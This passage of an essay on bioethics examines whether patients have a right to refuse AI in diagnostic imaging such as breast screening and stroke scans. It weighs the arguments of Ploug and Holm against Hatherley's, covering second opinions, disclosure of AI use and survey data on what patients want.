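If all four are true, patients should be able to refuse. Ploug and Holm describe this right as protecting the citizen "as a political actor". A woman could therefore refuse even if she agreed that the software reads mammograms better than people do.

The right would let a patient insist that doctors alone make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, but it would not let her insist that they avoid all equipment containing AI. Hatherley distinguishes a weak right to refuse a diagnosis made entirely by AI from a strong right to refuse one that involves AI at all. Most patients would need the strong right to refuse AI, because a radiologist usually makes the final decision.

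### Whose concerns count, and why single out AI?

Hatherley mainly objects that, under the first premise, patients would have far too many rights. For example, people have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which American insurers control costs partly by limiting patients' choice of doctors and treatments. Yet patients have no right to refuse managed care and still receive the same treatment.

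One reply is that the right could depend on how easily an institution can honour it. A screening centre can leave one mammogram out of the software, whereas an insurer can't suspend its whole system for one patient. Some patients would then still have a right to refuse, but a rational concern would not be enough by itself to establish it.

The second premise creates a practical problem, because somebody would have to judge each patient's reasons. A woman who objects on religious grounds, or who simply dislikes the idea, might not qualify. Basing the right on autonomy would be simpler. Patients can already refuse treatment for any reason, according to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a study of AI in a clinical pathway. But according to the same study, medical professionals decide how to process samples, and it is unclear whether a patient could refuse to have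 AI analyse her slides.

One objection to a right to refuse is that a patient who agrees to a blood test doesn't choose the analyser, so she shouldn't get to choose whether AI reads her scan either. A patient interviewed for *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study of stroke care, took this view. The patient said that nobody asks patients whether a doctor may use a computer, and that doctors must be free to choose their methods.

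Ploug and Holm think AI differs from a doctor in ways that are relevant to the right to refuse. A doctor can explain a diagnosis to suit the patient, and can reconsider it if the patient objects. A program with fixed settings repeats its mistake whenever it gets the same data. But a badly calibrated blood analyser does too, so repeating mistakes doesn't distinguish AI from other instruments.

Their point about automation bias is more convincing. An analyser that measures haemoglobin gives the doctor a fact to interpret, whereas software that leaves a tumour unmarked can change how the doctor reads the image, as seems to have happened in the Nottingham experiment. This supports distinguishing measuring from judging rather than AI from older machines. Cell-sorting software would count as judging even though it is a laboratory instrument.

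A sceptic could also challenge the fourth premise by pointing out that one refusal will not stop a monopoly. In the screening studies with known figures, at most 0.5% of women opted out, too few to affect how a health service buys software. Ploug and Holm could answer that people have a right to vote even though one vote rarely decides an election.

### If the human-only reading is worse

AI-assisted reading may be more accurate, and if it is, a woman who refuses it gets worse care. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading did. If that gain applied to her, she would give up about a 1 in 700 chance of having a cancer found at that visit, though some of those cancers might never have harmed her.

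This justifies telling her about the difference, but it only weakly supports overruling her. She is allowed to decline screening altogether, even though double reading detects roughly five cancers per 1,000 and she would lose the chance of having one found. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, many respondents thought patients should be able to reject AI even if the choice was unwise. One compared such patients to people who oppose vaccines. The comparison is imperfect because refusing a vaccine can also put others at risk, while the medical risk of refusing AI falls mainly on the woman.

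The objection also depends on which program the patient refuses. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* defends a duty to permit and invest in medical AI, but only where it improves care, access or efficiency. A woman who refused the older detection software in American clinics would probably have lost nothing.

Human-only reading could get worse over time if radiologists lose practice. One respondent to the pilot survey asked whether patients could still refuse AI if people had lost the skill to read scans or were no longer available to do it. If hospitals let that happen, patients will gain less and less from a right to refuse.

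### Staff time and built-in AI

Hatherley objects that offering diagnosis both with and without AI would mean running parallel systems, which could take money and staff from other patients. That risk depends on the service. British breast screening could offer a human-only route cheaply, but a hospital that had to hire a night radiologist for one or two refusals a year would pay much more.

*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns language models, offers a reasonable compromise. Clinicians should respect a refusal where this is safe and feasible, and should not punish the patient for it, but the hospital need not maintain a complete second system. The clinician should explain the consequences of refusing, which may include a slower review.

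AI inside equipment is harder to avoid. Hatherley suggests, for example, that all of a hospital's X-ray, MRI or ECG machines might use machine learning. Holm also acknowledges that built-in AI may in practice remove the freedom to get a diagnosis without it. The 2020 proposal avoids part of this objection because it lets doctors use equipment containing AI. A hospital could keep a scanner that uses AI to sharpen images, but a radiologist would read those images without AI marks or scores.

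A patient can only partly opt out of a worklist that AI sorts by urgency. Staff could place her scan by hand, but the AI would still affect her wait by moving other patients ahead of her or behind her. When AI can't be avoided, Ploug and Holm fall back on a right to demand less of it. Hatherley thinks this fallback severely weakens their rationale. That seems too strong, since someone who worries about AI's growing power can reasonably want to limit its role even if she can't end it. But the fallback would do little for someone with a religious objection to any involvement of AI.

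### Contesting a diagnosis and getting a second opinion

Ploug and Holm have also argued for a right to contest an AI diagnosis. To use this right, a patient needs four kinds of information: what data the system used, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how it and the clinicians divided the work. A woman recalled after screening could ask whether anyone had tested the program on women like her, or whether a radiologist had suspected anything before seeing the AI's marks. She could then challenge the result without refusing AI altogether.

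In 2023 they proposed a right to a second opinion, which the health service would have to provide. They argue that people have a right to protect themselves from harm, and that AI will inevitably cause some harm through inaccurate or biased decisions. In their view, a second opinion protects patients better than a refusal does, and there is no compelling reason to deny patients a second opinion.

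Ploug and Holm think refusal protects patients less well than a second opinion, for three reasons. Refusal lets a patient avoid a wrong AI diagnosis but not correct one. She also loses the benefits of AI, and as those benefits grow, she may feel pressure to give up her right. These are fair criticisms of refusal as protection from harm, but they don't refute the 2020 argument, which was about acting on political concerns. A second opinion doesn't address a patient's fear that AI will dominate medicine, especially as Ploug and Holm would let another AI provide it.

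A second opinion also protects patients poorly in screening, because a woman with a false all-clear has no reason to ask for one. In the invented screening round of 1,000 women, two of the 960 given the all-clear had cancer. All 960 would have to ask for a second opinion to be sure of including those two, which would amount to double reading. The right to a second opinion is more useful to someone who has a diagnosis and is deciding about treatment.

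If the second opinion comes from AI, it must be independent of the first. Suppose two programs each miss 10% of cancers. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer 1% of the time. But if the second program misses half of the cancers the first missed, that rises to 5%. Programs trained on similar images may well make the same mistakes. Ploug and Holm say researchers still need to work out what counts as independent.

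They also want patients to have a right to be offered a fully automated diagnosis if it is likely to be better than one involving a human. This right would complement Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions.

Ploug and Holm still support some right to refuse. Holm's 2024 presentation lists a right to human-only care alongside contestation and second opinions. A later commentary led by Ploug calls for a right to give or withdraw consent, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. It mentions refusal only for diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without consent, although withdrawing consent could have much the same effect.

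### Hatherley's case against a duty to disclose

A patient can't refuse or contest AI that she doesn't know about. But Hatherley argues that clinicians do nothing wrong if they don't tell patients that AI helped them make a decision. In Hatherley's view, if a program is too risky, the hospital should fix it or stop using it, not ask the patient to accept the risk. Otherwise, hospitals and developers could use disclosure to avoid responsibility for bad software.

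The warning about responsibility is sound, but testing and disclosure are compatible. Hatherley also relies on some doubtful protections, such as heatmaps, on which the evidence is contradictory, and experts' frequent distrust of algorithms, which might offset their tendency to follow them. In Nottingham, the same readers who rejected many of the program's false marks still missed cancers it had left unmarked, so their distrust of its marks did not protect patients whose cancers it missed.

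Hatherley also denies that patients' preferences can determine what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but this would not oblige doctors to reveal their sexuality. The example shows that a survey of patients' preferences can't by itself create a duty to disclose. But AI advice can change a diagnosis, while a doctor's sexuality has no bearing on whether the diagnosis is right.

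Hatherley argues that if a doctor can explain a diagnosis only by saying that the AI produced it, disclosing the AI's use won't help the patient understand. On this view, the real fault is that the AI had too large a role. The argument is persuasive about explanations, but a patient who knows that AI was used can at least ask for another opinion.

*Materiality and practicality*, a response to Hatherley, agrees that upfront disclosure should not be mandatory but finds problems in the reasoning. *Data over dialogue* (2025) defends the ethical duty to disclose, which Hatherley rejects. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* appeals to honesty, arguing that clinicians should answer questions about the AI truthfully even if most people wouldn't care about it. It adds that a patient who would care may not think to ask.

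Hatherley's conclusion also covers only whether it is wrong not to tell patients about the AI. It leaves open whether telling them would be better, so a hospital could accept the whole argument and still decide to tell them. And if a woman has a right to refuse in a place where refusal is easy, the hospital must tell her about the AI so that she can use that right.

### Two patients

A woman might ask a screening centre that has two human readers available not to use AI on her mammogram. Her refusal requires one extra human reading, which took around half a minute in the Nottingham experiment. Asking her to prove that her concerns were rational would take longer. She may lose a small chance of early detection, but she can understand and accept that risk. The centre can also leave the software out without replacing its X-ray machine.

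None of the objections is strong enough to justify turning her down. They do show that her claim rests mostly on autonomy and on how easily the centre can meet her request, so it would be weaker if the centre no longer had a second human reader.

A man might arrive at a small hospital at night with a suspected stroke. Software can check his brain scan within minutes, but the only radiologist on duty works remotely and has six equally urgent scans waiting, each taking ten minutes. If the man refuses the AI and waits his turn, it will be an hour before anyone starts on his scan, and a delay in treating a stroke can cause permanent disability. If the radiologist reads his scan first, the six other patients each wait ten minutes longer.

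If he understands this and still refuses, the hospital should respect his decision, as it would if he refused treatment. His symptoms may entitle him to a place near the front of the queue, but refusing doesn't entitle him to overtake people who are just as ill or oblige the hospital to keep another radiologist on duty. The stroke may have left him unable to make the decision, in which case staff can't treat his words as a valid refusal.

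The patient can refuse AI, but he can't get a prompt reading without it. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. Ploug and Holm's later proposal might help other patients in his position, because a second program could check the first within minutes. It would not help him, because he objects to AI itself.

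### What patients say they want

The main survey on AI in radiology comes from Beaumont Hospital in Dublin. News reports from 2025 and 2026 include figures of 1,041 and 1,024 people, both from this survey. The smaller figure is the number of patients who answered a question about blame, according to AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports*.

Patients filled in a voluntary 16-item questionnaire in the radiology waiting areas between July 2024 and April 2025. The table combines AuntMinnie's figures with those in Morton's *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader*.

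| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| AI in healthcare is a good idea | 55.1% agreed |
| Would allow a radiologist and AI to interpret their images | 67.3% agreed |
| Would allow AI as the sole reader | 20.4% agreed |
| Would prefer a radiologist even if AI were more accurate | 67.2% |
| Patients should know if AI helps to report their images | 96.0% (993 of 1,034) |
| Who is at fault if a radiologist and AI both read a scan and the result is wrong | 64.1% blamed both (656 of 1,024) |

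On how to tell patients, 53.4% chose a written form and 33.6% a verbal one. AuntMinnie describes the written option as "communication", but *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, by Briody, Singh and colleagues, calls both options consent. The difference matters because only a request for consent implies that the patient may say no.

The survey shows that wanting to know about AI is different from wanting to refuse it. Only 4% of respondents did not want to be told, and 67.3% would accept a radiologist working with AI, so at least 63% both wanted to be told and accepted AI. By the same calculation, at least 54% wanted to be asked for consent and would have agreed. People may want to know so that they can ask questions or know whom to blame for a mistake.

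The results on AI as sole reader are better evidence of a wish to refuse. They support the weak right, to refuse a diagnosis that AI makes alone, much more than the strong one. Some of the third who did not agree to a radiologist working with AI may want the strong right, but others may have been undecided. The survey is also limited because it took place at one hospital, patients chose whether to take part, and 85.4% of participants were white Irish.

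Americans show a similar wish to know. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 (Ashoo, 2026, *Disclosure Without Control*), and 72% called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Only 16% said that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% didn't know. The survey also found that 53% felt they had little or no control over its use (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*), though someone who wants more control may still choose the AI.

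Survey answers also depend on the question asked. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* covers another Pew poll, in which most Americans had qualms about AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Two weeks later, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reported that most patients were comfortable with AI contributing to their care if human oversight remained.

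Some patients want a choice. In focus groups for *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, participants thought people should be able to opt out if they felt strongly, and wanted to be able to dispute the AI's recommendations. Focus groups can't show how common this wish is, and people who value the option may not use it. A better survey would describe the drawbacks of refusing, for instance by asking people to choose between a reading with AI today and a human-only reading in three weeks.
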